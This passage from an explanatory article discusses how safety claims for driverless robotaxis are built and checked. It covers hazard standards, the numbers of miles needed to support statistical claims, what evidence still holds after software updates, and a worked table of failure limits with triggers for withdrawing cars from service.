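3. They reduce the risk, for instance by relying more on lidar, slowing down, or keeping cars off certain streets at sunset.
4. They test the result on recorded drives, in simulation and with a dummy on a track.
5. They decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking for the problem once the cars are in service.

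Khan and colleagues summarise a study that applied parts of ISO 26262 and an earlier version of ISO 21448 to a generic robotaxi. The study identified 42 vehicle-level hazards. The sensor malfunctions behind them included failing to detect an object, detecting it only intermittently, and continuing to report the same object.

A list of hazards can include only those its makers have encountered or imagined. They may not think to include an officer disappearing behind a passing vehicle until after a collision. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the terminology of industry standards emphasises specifically identified hazards and carries over assumptions from cars with a human supervisor. ISO 21448 directs companies to search for unknown hazards, but no search can prove that none remain.

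Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It sets out what the whole safety case for a vehicle without a human driver has to address, including perception and machine learning, but does not prescribe a technology or a maximum crash rate. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. For example, if a company claims that its cars detect traffic cones from at least 80 metres away, it can count how often they detect cones only at shorter distances, and a rising count would disprove the claim before a car hit anyone.

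Waymo separates its safety case from its crash statistics, which it calls retrospective. Before releasing new software, it tests the software against acceptance criteria covering the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. In the safety case, Waymo explains why this process shows an "absence of unreasonable risk", and it later uses the crash record to check the process. So Waymo does not base its decision that a release is safe enough on having fewer crashes than human drivers. However, its public summary gives no numerical limits for these criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how many entries into closed lanes the company would have accepted.

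### How many miles a claim needs

If an event happens at an average rate r per mile, and the events are independent, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. A company that has observed no events can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. To show fewer than one event per 10 million miles, it needs

n = 3 / (1/10,000,000) = 30 million miles without an event.

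One event along the way raises the requirement to about 47 million miles, and two raise it to 63 million.

In 2016 RAND applied this rule to road deaths. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. No company was close to that distance at the time. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the RAND article does not mention two earlier analyses of the same problem, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini.

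Shorter tests provide almost no evidence about death rates. Average human drivers would cover 10 million miles without a death about 90 percent of the time. California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a human driver before a company can get a driverless permit for an ordinary car, according to the California Assembly. Even with no injury crashes, that distance shows only that the injury-crash rate is below one per 17,000 miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about one per 265,000 miles. Meeting the requirement can give the state some experience of the company's testing, but it is not statistical evidence of safety.

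The US death rate has changed little since RAND's estimate. NHTSA put it at about 1.2 per 100 million miles for 2024, so RAND's calculation would now require 250 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, but its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by September 2025, so the rule for zero events does not apply. In June 2026, the California Assembly still counted two deaths across all driverless companies.

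The right comparison is with human drivers' involvement in fatal crashes, about once per 56 million miles by The Argument's estimate. This rate is higher than the death rate because one death often involves two or more vehicles. Over Waymo's distance, human drivers would have been involved in 4.8 fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have a 14 percent chance of being involved in two or fewer. The record therefore suggests fewer deaths but does not establish that there are fewer. If the count stayed at two, the chance would drop below 5 percent at about 353 million miles.

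### Evidence after an update or on a new kind of road

All these calculations assume that the fleet stays the same while the miles accumulate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Koopman objects that every software update, and every change in the cars' surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. Taken literally, this would leave companies with very little evidence. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a month and gets new software every month, the miles from one release alone could never show that an event happens less often than once in 1.3 million miles.

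Some evidence from before a software update still applies afterwards, but its value depends on how sure the company is that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Suppose the company is 95 percent sure, and that if the behaviour did change, the update causes one dangerous event per 100,000 miles. The expected rate is then at least 0.05 × 1/100,000, or one per 2 million miles, and no number of miles driven with the old software can lower that minimum. To make a stronger claim, the company has to reduce the 5 percent, for example by replaying recorded scenes through both versions and examining every difference.

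Old safety evidence is easier to reuse after an update in a modular stack, where updating the maps leaves the pedestrian detector unchanged. Less of that evidence still applies if a company retrains a single end-to-end network.

Companies can also count encounters instead of miles. Waymo's school-bus failure led to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If a company first installed such software on a few cars that together drove 100,000 miles a week, it would wait 12 weeks on average for the first citation. But if it staged 300 encounters with stopped school buses and the cars handled all of them, it could say with 95 percent confidence that they fail in fewer than 1 percent of such encounters. However, the staged buses may differ from real ones in a way that matters.

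A new kind of road is a bigger change than most updates. City miles provide evidence about braking and vehicle detection, but little about how the car handles freeway closures. One of the UK's draft principles is that comparisons with human drivers should use comparable places and circumstances. Waymo argues that good results build confidence in its approval process, and so in its expansion into new areas. That is reasonable up to a point, but Waymo also approved the freeway driving that led to two recalls in 2026, the second after its first fix failed.

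### A worked claim

A hypothetical company might run 1,000 robotaxis that drive a total of 4 million miles a month, only on city streets. Its safety claim might state the overall injury rate and set a separate limit for each kind of failure, so that a good record on one kind could not hide a bad record on another.

| Failure | Limit | Evidence | Trigger for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless braking | One needless hard stop per 20,000 miles | Independent reviewers watch video of every hard stop | 250 in a month, or one injury: return to the previous software |
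| Immobilisation | One per 50,000 miles | A log of every car that a person had to move, and every other stop of over five minutes in a traffic lane | 110 in a month, or two delayed emergency vehicles: fewer cars in the area |
| Hazardous motion | One per 10 million miles | 30 million miles without an event, plus 3,000 staged or replayed encounters with each known hazard | One event: no driving in that setting. Two in a month: a safety driver in every car |
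| Common-cause failure | At most 20 cars stuck at once for the same reason | Drills with the city, and a test in which every car asks for remote assistance within ten minutes | Ten cars: no new rides in the area. More than 20: no service until the company has fixed the cause |

Before April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car, and these milder steps make it easier to act early.

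The limit for needless braking is 200 events a month. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 14 (the square root of 200), so a count of 250 would almost certainly mean that something had changed. The limit for immobilisation is 80 events a month, with a typical variation of about 9.

The claim about hazardous motion counts a car that enters a closed lane or passes a stopped school bus, even if it hits nothing. Waymo's school-bus failure alone would have exceeded the limit by a factor of about eight. A fleet exactly at the limit would have at least one event in 33 percent of months and at least two in 6 percent. One event in a month is therefore weak evidence that the fleet has exceeded its limit, but it is a good reason to restrict all the cars, because they run the same software.

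The common-cause limit applies to the size of an event, not how often it happens. By the rule of three, the company would need 30 years without a citywide failure to show that one happens less than once a decade. It can't wait that long, so the evidence has to come from drills, which cover only the failures that someone anticipated.

The four limits also take different amounts of time to check. The fleet drives a million miles a week, and at the limit for needless hard stops it would make about 50 in that distance, so a change in braking shows up quickly. Checking the limit for hazardous motion takes 30 million miles, or 30 weeks. If engineers raised the threshold for braking, the fleet would appear to improve within a week, while any increase in hazardous motion could take months to appear. A sudden drop in needless braking should therefore also prompt the company to replay the staged hazards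 through the new software before more cars receive it.
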